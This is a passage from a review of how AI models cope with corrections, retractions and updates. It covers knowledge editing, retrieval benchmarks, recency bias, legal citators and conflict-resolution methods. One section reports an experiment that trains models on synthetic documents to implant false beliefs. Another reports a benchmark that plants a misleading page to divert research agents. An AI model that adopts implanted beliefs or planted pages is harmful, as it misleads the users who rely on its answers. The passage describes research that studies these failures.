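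In realistic tests on Llama 2 7B, six editing methods had an average success rate of 38.5%, ranging from 1.2% for GRACE to 61.1% for FT-M, a fine-tuning method. The edits targeted mistakes the models had made on general-knowledge questions, so they are closer to corrections than to updates, although the mistakes were the models' own.

These figures are for one edit at a time, each made to a fresh copy of the model. A developer maintaining an assistant would have to make thousands of edits to the same copy. After 1,000 edits, ROME's success rate on all three models tested was 0.1%, and the models kept at most 2.8% of their original answers to unrelated questions. FT-M's success rate was higher, at 40.5% on average, but it also damaged unrelated answers.

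The leakage in ROME's formula suggests one reason for this. Suppose each of 1,000 edits shifts the value for some unrelated subject by 5% of the size of a typical edit, in a random direction. The shifts partly cancel, but they typically add up to $\sqrt{1000}\times 5\%$, or about 158% of an edit. That would be enough to overwhelm whatever the layer stored about the subject, including an earlier edit. The 5% is invented, but Yang and colleagues found that later batches of edits quickly undid earlier ones in MEMIT, a related method.

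*Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that R-ROME, a repaired version of ROME, avoids sudden collapse and that performance on general language tasks declines slowly. Yang and colleagues also used R-ROME but found worse results, so the two accounts probably rely on different measures. A model can lose nearly all its edited facts before it does badly on general language tasks.

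### Editing compared with retrieval

*RAG or Learning?* (Liu, Cao and Li, 2026) directly compared editing, fine-tuning and retrieval. Its dataset contains only updates, dated from January 2024 to October 2025, including new company leaders, football transfers and economic policies. The table shows the share of questions that Llama 3.1 8B, whose training data ends in December 2023, answered correctly with each method.

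| Method | One change | Several changes to one subject | Changes across several subjects | Facts from before 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 1% | 2% | 46% |
| ROME | 3% | 1% | 0% | 11% |
| MEMIT | 8% | 1% | 0% | 25% |
| WISE (editing with added memory) | 11% | 2% | 2% | 47% |
| Fine-tuning | 71% | 4% | 10% | 35% |
| Ordinary retrieval | 80% | 40% | 17% | 11% |
| Chronos (retrieval with a timeline) | 92% | 64% | 61% | 50% |

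None of the three editing methods did better on new facts than the unedited model, and ROME did considerably worse. Fine-tuning taught the model individual changes but not how to combine them. For example, it could often name who held a post on a given date, but not everyone who had held it that year.

Retrieval did best on the new facts, but ordinary retrieval cut accuracy on older facts from 46% to 11%. The test's design probably explains most of this drop, because the database held only facts from 2024 onwards. A question about the richest person in 2014 would have retrieved only irrelevant recent names, though a web search could have found the right answer. Liu and colleagues addressed the problem in their own system, Chronos, by having the model add what it had learned in training about earlier events to the timeline. Removing this step from the GPT-4o version cut accuracy on older facts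 from 64% to 6%. The database also stored every fact as a short dated entry, so retrieval from real web pages would probably do less well.

### Training on documents marked as false

Most of the retracted papers that Gracia checked in a public training collection had no retraction notice with them. An experiment by Slocum and colleagues suggests that adding the notices as labels at the top of the documents may not be enough.

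They repeated their training with a disclaimer at the top of every synthetic document. One version stated that the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. Another also listed which parts were false. After training, they asked Llama questions without showing it the documents, and used another model to classify the answers as agreeing with the false claim or the true one.

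The disclaimers clearly helped only with "egregious" facts, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They made little or no difference to more plausible ones, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane, or that the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022. Yet when the team asked models directly whether the documents were trustworthy, the models' answers readily mentioned the disclaimer. Even labelling each text a fake document from "Makebelievistan" didn't help with the plausible facts.

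In one clear exception, the team trained the model on chats that began with an instruction to pretend the false facts were true. When they removed the instruction for testing, the model no longer gave answers based on those facts. Putting the same instruction at the top of documents only partly prevented the model from adopting the false facts. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the chats changed how the model plays a role without changing its ordinary answers.

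Part of the explanation may be that training adjusts the weights to make every word in a document easier to predict. A generic disclaimer is the same each time, so the model soon predicts it perfectly and has little more to learn from it. The rest of the text, about 500 word fragments per document, keeps presenting the false claim in new ways. Slocum and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

The experiment also differs from ordinary training on retracted papers because it used tens of thousands of documents about a single claim, none of which included arguments for the truth. Training data on a famous retraction would also include news stories and papers explaining what went wrong, which might well counter the claim more effectively than a label.

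Slocum and colleagues tested the trained models without the documents or disclaimers in the prompt, so the models could draw only on what training had left in their weights. The results therefore don't show that a model ignores a correction in its context. An assistant that retrieves a labelled paper has the label in its input when it answers, and its weights don't change. In Thelwall's test, models usually recognised a retraction when the paper's title included the label. To compare the two situations directly, researchers could put one of the marked documents in the prompt of a model that wasn't trained on them and ask the same questions, without mentioning whether the document is reliable.

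## Can an assistant trust the newest source too much?

A correction comes after the claim it corrects, but most later pages aren't corrections. Suppose a good trial found that a supplement lowers blood pressure, and a search also returns a newer page that seems to contradict it. The newer page might misreport the trial, cover a different dose or different patients, or be a letter to the journal with a weak argument. It might also be an old article with a new date, like some of the forgeries in TREK. In all these cases the assistant should keep the original claim, though it may need to mention the dispute.

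### How far a later page should move the answer

Bayes' rule gives a benchmark for how much a piece of later evidence $E$ should change the odds that the original claim is right:

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid E)}{P(\text{wrong}\mid E)}=\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(E\mid\text{right})}{P(E\mid\text{wrong})}$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the odds start at 9 to 1 in favour of the original claim, or 90%. If a page like the new one is five times more likely to appear when the claim is wrong, finding it reduces the odds to 9 to 5. The original claim is still probably right, at 9/14 or about 64%. If the new page is instead a formal retraction, and that is 500 times more likely when the claim is wrong, the odds fall from the original 9 to 1 to 9 to 500, or about 2%.

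| Later evidence | How much likelier if the claim is wrong | Odds for the original | Probability that the original is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the original page with a new date | 1 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| Retraction for plagiarism alone | 1 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| One rebuttal | 5 | 9 to 5 | 64% |
| Two independent rebuttals | 25 | 9 to 25 | 26% |
| Retraction for unreliable data | 500 | 9 to 500 | 2% |

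The formula has no term for the date. A later date matters only if it changes the ratio, for example because the later author had more data. The original claim becomes more likely wrong than right only if the new evidence has a ratio above nine, which has to come from its content or the authority of whoever published it. An assistant should therefore give content and authority more weight than the date. Updates are different because they concern whether a claim that was true still holds, and a page written before the change can't show that.

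### Artificial dates on unchanged passages

Search engines reward fresh pages, and a trivial edit can reset a page's "last updated" date. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models used as rerankers also favor a page just because its date is newer. They used 129 queries from two public search tests and seven models from 2023 and 2024: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, and small and large versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5.

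Each model first reranked the top 100 BM25 results for a query. The team then put an invented publication date in front of every passage and changed nothing else. The passage in last place got 1 January 2025, and each passage above it got a date one year earlier, so the top result appeared to come from 1926. The model then reranked the dated list.

The average publication year of the top ten results rose by between 0.8 years (Qwen 2.5 72B) and 4.8 years (Llama 3 8B). Sorting purely by date would have raised it by 90 years, so the models still ranked mainly by relevance. But some individual passages moved a long way, by as many as 95 places.

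In a second experiment, Fang and colleagues asked four open models to choose the more relevant of two passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. They then dated the chosen passage 1980 and the other 2025, and asked again. On average, Qwen 2.5 72B reversed its choice in 8.9% of pairs, Qwen 2.5 7B in 12.1%, Llama 3 70B in 21.0% and Llama 3 8B in 25.2%.

Both experiments probably overstate the effect of dates. In the first experiment, the top ten passages started with the ten oldest dates, so even a random change in which passages made the top ten would raise the average year. The second experiment counted every reversal as a move towards the newer date, but adding any text to two equally relevant passages might cause a reversal. Fang and colleagues report no run in which every passage got the same date, which would have measured how much the results change when the dates don't differ.

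The passages also didn't contradict each other, and picking the newer of two equally relevant passages does little harm. With corrections, however, a reranker could move a republished false claim above an older fact-check.

### Newer tests of dates

Two tests from autumn 2026 look at the next step, where the model has both documents and must answer. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) gave models an older and a newer revision of the same Wikipedia page, each with the time of the edit. One pair concerned the ice hockey player Jordan Harris, whose team changed from the Columbus Blue Jackets to the Boston Bruins. The question was about 16 July 2025, when the newer revision was already online.

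Each revision also had a collection date, the date software fetched the copy. This date has no bearing on the answer, since fetching an old page today doesn't update it. In one condition, the newer revision had a collection date of 16 July and the older one 17 July. In the other, Oh and colleagues swapped the dates. Across 595 pages, the swap lowered the accuracy of five open-weight models by 38 to 51 percentage points. Qwen 2.5 72B's accuracy fell from 77.1% to 28.3%.

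The older revision lowered accuracy when it had the earlier of the two collection dates, so a preference for the newest date doesn't explain the result. The models seem to have favoured whichever revision had a collection date matching the date in the question. When the older revision had the question's date and the newer one had the day before, accuracy still fell by 29 to 40 points. When both dates were months after the question, swapping them changed accuracy by at most 6.2 points. Telling the models not to choose by collection date barely helped.

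Current frontier models did far better. On a separate set of 128 pages, the swap lowered the accuracy of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 by at most 2.3 points. With invented records and a low reasoning setting, Claude lost 14.1 points, mostly because longer answers failed an exact-match test, but 99.6% of its answers still contained the right value. Most of this evidence probably concerns updates rather than corrections, although Oh and colleagues didn't establish how many of the Wikipedia edits corrected an error.

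In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) found something closer to ordinary recency bias in four small Qwen3 models (0.6 to 8 billion parameters). In one scenario, an official calendar puts a meeting in Room B and a stored note says Room A. When the note was plainly old, the 8B model never followed it. Hu and Ramachandran then varied the note's date, source, label and position in every combination. Dating the note later than the calendar entry made the 8B model follow it 56 percentage points more often, compared with 26 points for the smallest model. Attributing the note to an official source added only 14 points for the 8B model and 13 for the smallest.

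A gap of one day was enough to cause the failure, and longer gaps added little. The larger models also read the dates more accurately, so the failure doesn't come from overlooking them. But following the note isn't obviously irrational, since the meeting may have moved if someone writes "Room A" the day after the calendar says Room B. The scoring treats the calendar as correct by definition, though a person in that position would probably check with the organiser.

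Models don't favour new material in every task. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) reports that when citing work for contrast, where a recent rebuttal would normally belong, five of six models chose papers that were on average 1.5 to 3.1 years older than those human authors chose. For some tasks, newness is also a poor guide to relevance. *Local Citation Recommendation Without Graph Signals* (2026) reports that adding publication date to a system that suggests citations for review papers generally made its suggestions worse.

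### Questions for which the newest version is wrong

Law is a good test of whether an assistant can set the newest text aside, because courts often have to apply the rules that were in force when something happened. For *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) wrote 197 questions about German law in which an older version of a statute applies. In one, a police officer orders a blood test for a suspected drunk driver in March 2017 without asking the judge on duty. The order was unlawful, because officers have been allowed to do this only since a change in the law took effect in August 2017.

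With web search, Claude Opus 4.5 fully succeeded in applying the right version on 62.8% of the questions about a single provision, GPT-5.2 on 45.1% and DeepSeek V3.2 on 15.0%. Average scores for the correct legal outcome (on a scale from 0 to 1) were 0.20 to 0.24 higher for events after October 2014 than for earlier ones, but without web search this gap wasn't statistically significant.

Prior and colleagues suspect that web search returns too many current versions, but they call their evidence for recency bias mixed. Germany has no official machine-readable archive of old versions of its statutes, so these may be hard to find online. In that case the models would fail because they lacked the right text, even if they had no bias toward newer versions.

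### One plausible page against a set of records

A later page can also mislead because it answers the question more directly than the evidence does. *DRNOISE* (2026) tests research agents, which search repeatedly before answering, on 100 invented tasks. One task is to find the supplier that had a valid safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No document gives the answer, so the agent has to combine certificates, delivery schedules and arrival times. Two separate sets of records each lead to Brindle Components.

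The researchers then added a single page to the searchable collection. It was a short trade-publication review that named a different supplier, Orison Fabrication. All the true records remained available. The results are averages over three runs:

| Model | Correct without the false page | Correct with it | Correctly solved tasks that switched to the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
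| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |

The agents seem to have failed in large part because they stopped searching too early. With the false page present, GPT-5.4 made 4.5 searches per task instead of 7.1, and it found a complete set of records for 16 tasks instead of 45. When the researchers put all the records in the prompt, the model solved all 100 tasks without the false page and 91 with it.

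A simple model shows how early stopping can ruin an otherwise competent agent. Suppose an agent needs $m$ further steps to disprove the false page, and has a probability $s$ of accepting that page and stopping at each step. Its chance of giving the false answer is

$$1-(1-s)^m.$$

If an agent has a 20% chance of stopping at each of five steps (an invented figure), the chance that it stops at one of them is $1-0.8^5$, or about 67%. The same agent could have a perfect score when no page offers a shortcut.

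Early stopping doesn't explain every failure. In one task, GPT-5.4's search twice returned a record showing that a shipment from Rook Machining, due at 11:30, arrived at 12:06. The search also returned enough evidence to identify the right supplier, but the agent still answered Rook Machining.

The apparent source of the false page mattered less than it should have. In a single run, when the page was a trade review, GPT-5.4 switched to the false answer on 84.0% of the tasks it had previously solved, compared with 82.7% when the page was an official audit report. An anonymous forum post with hedged wording still led to the false answer 54.3% of the time. With the false page present, general advice to verify the answer raised the number of correct answers from 12 to 28 out of 100. A specific warning about summaries that directly state an answer raised it to 67, but a developer wouldn't normally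 know in advance what to warn about.

*DRNOISE* doesn't test recency. The false review in the published example has the same date as the certificates in the question, and nothing presents it as an update. In the main test, the collection also never includes a direct statement of the right answer, so an agent that trusts direct statements always gets the answer wrong. Most such statements on the real web are probably true, so trusting them is more reasonable than these scores suggest. In a variant that replaced one set of records with a report stating the true answer, GPT-5.4 got 63 of the 100 tasks right.

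The same weakness would help a clear fact-check, but it could also lead an assistant to favor a news story that repeats the original claim in one sentence over a reanalysis buried in data tables.

### Are models easier to mislead than to correct?

Qu and colleagues' experiment with simulated peers compares the two kinds of influence directly. It tests social pressure, not retrieval, because the peers named an answer without giving reasons or documents. In the table, a harmful change turns a right answer into a wrong one, and a beneficial change does the reverse.

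| Model | Harmful changes, divided peers | Harmful changes, all peers wrong | Beneficial changes, divided peers | Beneficial changes, all peers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4.1% | 95.5% | 55.6% | 98.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.8% | 79.6% | 44.0% | 59.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10.5% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 51.7% | 61.3% | 24.4% | 39.9% |
| All four | 15.6% | 62.9% | 32.7% | 51.5% |

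Overall, wrong peers had a much larger effect than right ones, but the baseline exaggerates this contrast. The baseline was a divided group, in which three of the six peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. This already pushed models towards the right answer, so unanimous right peers had less room to help. Qwen followed a unanimous group almost every time, whether it was right or wrong. For Mistral, right peers had a larger effect than wrong ones.

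As one attempted remedy, Qu and colleagues asked the models to reconsider after hearing from their peers. Harmful changes fell from 63.9% to 41.2% when the peers were unanimously wrong, but beneficial changes also fell, from 52.7% to 33.4%, when the peers were unanimously right. The models became less likely to change their answers at all, without getting better at telling good advice from bad. An assistant trained to resist misleading pages could similarly become worse at accepting corrections.

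To avoid that trade-off, a model would have to weigh each source by its reliability, as Bayes' rule requires. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tested whether 13 models do this, the newest being GPT-5. They asked each model questions with numerical answers, such as Angola's ratio of pupils to teachers in a given year. They then told the model that a named news site gave a certain figure and asked the question again. The 132 sites ranged from highly reliable to very unreliable, and most of the figures were false.

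When two sites gave the same figure for the same question, the 13 models changed their answers more for the more reliable site 51 to 52% of the time. A model that ignored reliability would do so half the time. Newer and larger models kept more of their correct answers (92% for GPT-5, compared with 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet), but they were no better at distinguishing reliable sites from unreliable ones.

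This seems to conflict with the results of Schuster and colleagues, whose models preferred government agencies to newspapers and newspapers to individuals. The most likely explanation is that models respond to broad types of source but hardly at all to differences between news sites. The models' own ratings of the sites correlated moderately with expert-based ones (0.41, where 1 would be perfect agreement), so they have some information about reliability. Asking for a rating first made them use it more.

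Ashkinaze and colleagues also tried a "Bayesian" prompt, which told models to combine their first answer with the new evidence in proportion to the source's reliability. The models distinguished better between good and bad sources, but they also changed their answers too much overall and abandoned more correct answers.

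## Which methods help corrections reach the answer?

Telling a model to weigh its sources more carefully tends to reduce one kind of mistake but cause another, as the "Bayesian" prompt did. Most of the methods below instead change what the model receives. Each fixes one stage between the search index and the answer. Their developers tested them mostly on updates, often with benchmarks they built themselves.

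### Looking up a paper's status before citing it

The easiest fix is at the indexing stage. Before an assistant cites a paper, software looks up the paper's DOI in the Retraction Watch database and adds any match to the model's input. This is safer than asking the model whether a paper has been retracted, since the models that Thelwall tested missed most retractions and occasionally reported ones that never happened.

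A look-up would have caught nearly all the retractions in the sample Gracia checked, but journals had issued those retractions at least two years earlier. Recent retractions are harder to keep up with. According to *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, publishers retracted more than 10,000 papers in 2023. At that pace, a three-month-old copy of the database lacks roughly 2,500 retractions.

Tay found that the result also has to reach the model, not just a badge on the search page. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measured a similar loss in Graphiti, a system that stores facts for AI agents. Graphiti correctly marked most outdated facts as invalid, but its default search didn't use the marks. A model answering from those search results was right 59.3% of the time. When Murshed changed the search to rank valid facts first, accuracy rose to 89.3%. This change required no new information, though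 the test covered only 150 facts, all of them updates.

### Legal citators

Lawyers have used status look-ups for much longer, through databases called citators that record how later courts treated each case. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *Validate Your Authority*, describe the three leading American citators, Shepard's (LexisNexis), KeyCite (Westlaw) and BCite (Bloomberg Law). Their editors read later decisions and attach labels to the earlier case, such as "overruled", "criticized" or "distinguished" (a later court found the facts too different for the case to apply). A lawyer can therefore quickly tell an overruled precedent from a disputed one, much as an assistant needs to tell a retraction from a rebuttal.

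For someone asking what the law is today, an overruling works more like an update than a correction, even though the overruling court often says the earlier court was wrong.

Citators make mistakes too. Comparisons from 2000 and 2018 found that citators missed or mislabelled a substantial share of negative treatments. Language models can't yet replace the editors, at least judging by models from 2025. Demir and Canbaz took 239 citations from the 2018 comparison and gave models the paragraphs in which the later court discussed the earlier case. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose an acceptable label out of five for 79.1% of the citations. Always answering "limited or distinguished" would have scored about 65%, because that label fitted 156 of them. Gemini recognised 21 of the 30 cases that later courts had invalidated.

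Models also missed overrulings even when given the full opinion. In *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025) gave five models 236 US Supreme Court opinions that explicitly overruled earlier cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro named every overruled case for 73.3% of the opinions and GPT-5 for 71.2%. GPT-5 scored 82.5% on opinions since 1954 but only 35.3% on those before 1882. The median opinion is about 17,600 words long, so providing a single line from a citator would replace a difficult search.

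A company's AI tool can rely on overruled cases even when the company has a citator. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, on more than 200 legal questions. The tools made false statements, or wrongly claimed a source's support, in 17 to 33% of their answers. In one answer, Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" test for abortion laws, although the Supreme Court had overruled the case behind that test in 2022. The study's 2024 preprint includes a Westlaw answer that relied on a panel's ruling after the full appeals court had overruled it.

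The 17 to 33% covers every kind of false answer, so it doesn't show how often the tools relied on overruled cases. The legal blog beSpacific also warns, in *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?*, that the study seems to have used older versions of the products. Since then, LexisNexis (2025) has added Shepard's "At Risk" signal to its AI assistant. The signal marks a case when a court has since rejected a point of law that the case took from another. Academic search tools could use an equivalent for papers that depend on a retracted result. But the signal is an orange symbol beside the case, which warns the reader without by itself changing what the assistant writes.

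Some users won't check an AI tool's answers. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes an October 2026 case in which the person who wrote the court filings admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

A later comparison suggests that closed legal databases are weaker than web search on questions that need the latest information. For Vals' *VLAIR* (2025), lawyers and law librarians graded three smaller legal tools and ChatGPT on about 200 questions. Accuracy was almost the same, at 78 to 81% for the legal tools and 80% for ChatGPT. The legal tools scored six points higher on source quality, except on questions that needed the latest information, where ChatGPT's web search gave it the advantage. LexisNexis and Westlaw didn't take part, and the source score doesn't measure overruled cases separately.

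Without a citator, it may be better not to search case law at all. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) describes a tool whose developers excluded case law, noting that appeal courts later reverse about 7.8% of lower-court decisions. At that rate, an answer citing five such decisions chosen at random has about a one-in-three chance ($1-0.922^5$) of including at least one that is later reversed. The tool instead searches briefs, internal documents and public directives, some of which contain alerts about overturned cases.

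### Searching by version and date

When a correction comes as a new version of a document, an index can record the order of the versions. *VersionRAG* (Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst, 2025) does this with a graph of linked records. A language model extracts each file's title and version number, and software groups the versions of each document and links them in order. The software also records what changed between neighbouring versions, either from a published list of changes or by comparing the texts. A language model then classifies each question as being about a version's contents, the list of versions or a change. Questions about contents go to an ordinary embedding search, limited to the right version where necessary.

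Huwiler and colleagues tested the system on their own benchmark of 100 questions about 34 software documents. The table includes GraphRAG, an existing method that links people, things and concepts but not versions.

| Language model | Ordinary RAG | GraphRAG | VersionRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 58% | 64% | 90% |
| GPT-4o mini | 53% | 57% | 79% |
| Llama 3 8B | 47% | 43% | 55% |

The benefit was much smaller with the weakest model, perhaps because VersionRAG relies on the model to build the graph and interpret the question. Building the index with DeepSeek cost $0.17 and took 25 minutes, compared with $6.67 and more than five hours for GraphRAG.

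VersionRAG's test questions concern software updates, and many name a version number, which users asking about a false claim won't do. Its most promising feature for corrections is that it compares the texts of different versions. With DeepSeek, VersionRAG correctly answered six of ten questions about changes missing from the changelogs, while the other methods answered at most one. The same comparison could detect a publisher's silent edits to a news article if the index kept the earlier copy. It couldn't link a false claim to a fact-check on another website, because those aren't versions of one document.

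*T-GRAG* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025) organises facts by date instead. It attaches a time to every fact in its graph and splits a question about several years into one question per year. For each year, it searches only that year's part of the graph, first for relevant subjects and then for individual facts about them. A language model then combines the answers. The team reports better results than ordinary RAG and GraphRAG on its own dataset of 2,292 questions about Audi's annual reports from 2012 to 2023.

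Most of those facts remain true. Audi's delivery figure for 2022 doesn't become false when the company publishes the 2023 figure. Filtering by date could even hide a correction, because the system dates facts by the period of the source text. If the 2023 report corrected a wrong figure for 2022, a question about 2022 might retrieve only the original figure. To avoid this, an index would need to store both the date a claim refers to and the date someone made it.

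A simpler option is to run a second search for corrections of whatever the first search found. Chauhan argues that retrieval should look for evidence about a claim's status as well as text that matches the question. There seems to be no published test of such a search, but in Bacellar's security experiment, keyword search found the fix far more often when the question gave the product's name and the flaw's ID than when it described the flaw. This suggests using exact names and identifiers in the second query. For a paper, the query should contain the title or DOI along with words such as "retraction", "correction" and "reanalysis". This adds one search and up to five more documents to read.

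### Showing the model the dates

Once both documents are in the context, the simplest aid is to print a date beside each one. FreshPrompt, a 2023 method, did this with search results and sorted them from oldest to newest. Search assistants now commonly use dated evidence, but Murshed's experiments show how much difference it can still make.

One study used 468 facts from Wikidata that had changed, such as which team a cyclist rode for. Ordinary similarity search ranked an outdated version first for 53.0% of them. Two models then answered from the top five results, with or without the year of each statement.

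| What the model received | Qwen 2.5 14B, no years | GLM-4.6, no years | Qwen 2.5 14B, years shown | GLM-4.6, years shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search results | 55.8% | 61.1% | 95.9% | 95.7% |
| The newer of the top two results moved to first place | 32.9% | 67.7% | 95.7% | 94.4% |
| All versions kept, newest first | 32.7% | 68.4% | 98.3% | 95.7% |
| Older versions overwritten | 98.3% | 97.9% | 98.3% | 97.2% |

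Placing the newer result first put the correct statement at the top for 92.5% of questions but made Qwen's answers worse. Reversing the order turned the loss into a gain, so Qwen apparently favoured the last result, as a smaller Qwen model did in the HoH tests. Including dates almost eliminated the problem for both models.

These conditions are ideal for methods that rely on dates, because every statement had a trustworthy year and the newest was always right, by design. Murshed does not cover retractions or other explicit corrections. Deleting older versions works just as well here but is riskier, because if the newer statement is wrong, nobody can recover the original.

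### Sorting conflicts by type

Choosing the newest value works for updates, but an answer about a dispute should present both sides. In *ConflictRAG*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) try to identify the type of conflict before the model answers. A small classifier compares the retrieved documents in pairs (ten pairs for five documents) and labels each pair as a factual conflict, a difference in time, a difference of opinion or no conflict. It handles 73% of pairs and passes the rest, where it is uncertain, to a language model. This costs $0.026 per question, compared with $0.068 when the language model checks every pair.

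When sources differ because they date from different times, the system gives priority to the newest one and mentions the change. When they differ in opinion, it reports each view. When they conflict on facts, it scores every source on authority, recency, relevance, specificity and consistency with the others, then gives more weight to the criteria that best separate the sources. For example, relevance gets no weight if all five documents are equally relevant.

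| Test set | Ordinary RAG | One prompt that detects and resolves conflicts | ConflictRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConflictQA | 49.2% | 63.1% | 68.9% |
| NQ-Conflict | 53.4% | 65.3% | 71.4% |
| AmbigQA | 46.8% | 60.5% | 65.8% |

Most of the improvement over ordinary RAG came from a single well-written prompt, which needs no classifier. ConflictRAG added 5.3 to 6.1 points. Some of that gain may reflect how the language model graded the answers, because removing ConflictRAG's notes about conflicts lowered the system's scores by 2.2 to 2.5 points.

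The team built NQ-Conflict by having GPT-4o insert conflicts. It treats ConflictQA as naturally occurring, although Xie and colleagues, who created that set, had ChatGPT write many of its opposing passages. The classifier was also trained on other questions from ConflictQA. AmbigQA is therefore the most independent test, but its questions are ambiguous, so differing answers may all be right.

None of the types is designed for retractions, which may withdraw a claim without offering another value. Favouring consistent sources could also count against a lone correction among copies of the original claim, although removing that criterion lowered source-selection accuracy by only 2.1%. In the TREK tests, asking a model to filter pages first helped mainly against forgeries.

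### Changing how the model chooses words

Decoding methods act while the model writes, by adjusting its scores for the possible next word fragments. Context-aware decoding computes these scores twice, with and without the retrieved text, and exaggerates the difference:

$$z=(1+\alpha)\,z_{\text{with}}-\alpha\,z_{\text{without}}$$

Suppose that a model given a current page about PayPal scores "Chriss" at 5.5 and "Lores" at 5.0, so it would still give the old name. Without the page, the scores are 5.0 and 1.0. With $\alpha=0.5$, "Chriss" gets $1.5\times5.5-0.5\times5.0=5.75$ and "Lores" gets $1.5\times5.0-0.5\times1.0=7.0$, so the model switches to the new name. Unlike knowledge editing, this method doesn't change the model's weights. But it would promote a false name from a bad page in the same way, and it doesn't help when the pages disagree.

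Li, Khondaker and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, address that second problem. Their method, DCCD, first asks the model whether each document contains enough information to answer the question. The probability of "yes" gives a score $q$ between 0 and 1. At every step, DCCD also measures how sharply the model prefers one next fragment when it reads that document alone, which gives a second score, $c$. It then finds the documents with the highest and lowest totals, $s=q+c$, and adjusts the ordinary scores:

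$$z=z_{\text{full}}+(s_{\text{high}}-s_{\text{low}})\,(z_{\text{high}}-z_{\text{low}})$$

The team built a benchmark, DRQA, from 568 invented company facts. Each question comes with a correct document and others that are outdated, false or irrelevant. DCCD raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 17.8% to 21.5% with five documents and from 10.6% to 13.0% with ten. The model's gains on four established benchmarks were under two points. Context-aware decoding didn't improve the model's DRQA score with five documents and slightly lowered it with ten.

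The gains are probably small because an outdated or false document also contains enough information to answer the question. The first score can filter out irrelevant documents, but it doesn't indicate which of three confident answers is current. DCCD also has to run the model separately on each document at every step, and it needs access to the model's scores, so someone using an ordinary chat product can't apply it.

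### Facts that a user told the assistant

Assistants also store what users tell them, and users rarely announce that an old fact no longer holds. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who says they cycle to work every day and, months later, mentions a broken leg. The later message doesn't mention cycling, but an assistant planning that week's commute should take the injury into account.

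Their benchmark contains 400 such changes, hidden in conversations of up to 150,000 word fragments. Each change has three questions: the first asks directly whether the old fact still holds, the second assumes that it does, and the third asks for help that depends on the new situation. In the table, a direct change, such as a move to another city, affects the fact itself, while an indirect change, such as the broken leg, affects it through something else.

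| System | Asked directly: direct / indirect change | Question assumes the old fact: direct / indirect | Practical request: direct / indirect | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% | 55.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 30% / 9.5% | 0% / 0% | 11% / 1.5% | 8.7% |
| CUPMem, using GPT-4o mini | 91% / 89% | 78% / 75% | 32% / 43% | 68.0% |

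Gemini usually identified a fact as out of date when asked, but mostly answered as if it were still true when the question assumed it was. Better search wouldn't have fixed this, since the models received both the old and new messages. LightMem, an existing memory system, retrieved the new message for 77.5% of the questions that assumed the old fact. Even when it retrieved the new message, it failed 99% of the time.

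Chao and colleagues designed CUPMem to review stored facts when a new message arrives. It looks for facts that the message might affect, even indirectly, and marks each as current, outdated, replaced or unknown. Later answers can use only facts marked current. This greatly improved GPT-4o mini's handling of false assumptions, but CUPMem did worse than Gemini on practical requests. The team tested CUPMem only on a benchmark they had created.

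All of these cases are updates, and some depend on doubtful inferences. In one, a desert scorpion in the user's boot is supposed to prove that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user might be travelling. Asking the user would often be better than silently rewriting a memory.

### Scoring an assistant's use of retracted papers

Developers need a measure to tell whether any of these repairs work. Chauhan proposes a retraction-aware score, which anyone can calculate from public retraction data:

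$$R_a=1-\frac{\text{retracted papers cited as support without a warning}}{\max(1,\ \text{all citations that support a claim})}$$

A citation that only discusses the history of a retracted paper doesn't count against the assistant. If an answer has 20 supporting citations and two cite retracted papers without a warning, its score is $1-2/20=0.90$. Chauhan hasn't scored any system, but estimates that a system citing broadly from the literature may often get about 0.998 because retractions are rare.

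A score that high can hide a serious failure. Suppose a developer asks an assistant 100 questions, and it cites ten sound papers in each of 99 answers. The last question is whether a disputed drug works, and the assistant answers yes, citing three papers, two of them retracted. That answer scores $1-2/3$, or 0.33. Pooling all 993 citations gives $1-2/993$, or 0.998, although the assistant may have given dangerous advice on the one question that tested how it handles retracted papers.

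The score is also easy to raise without fixing any errors. Adding 20 sound citations to the first example raises it from 0.90 to 0.95. An assistant gets a perfect 1 if it repeats a retracted finding from memory and cites nothing, or if it cites a review based entirely on retracted trials. Developers should therefore report contested questions separately and count how many conclusions would lose their support without the retracted work.

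### One query from start to finish

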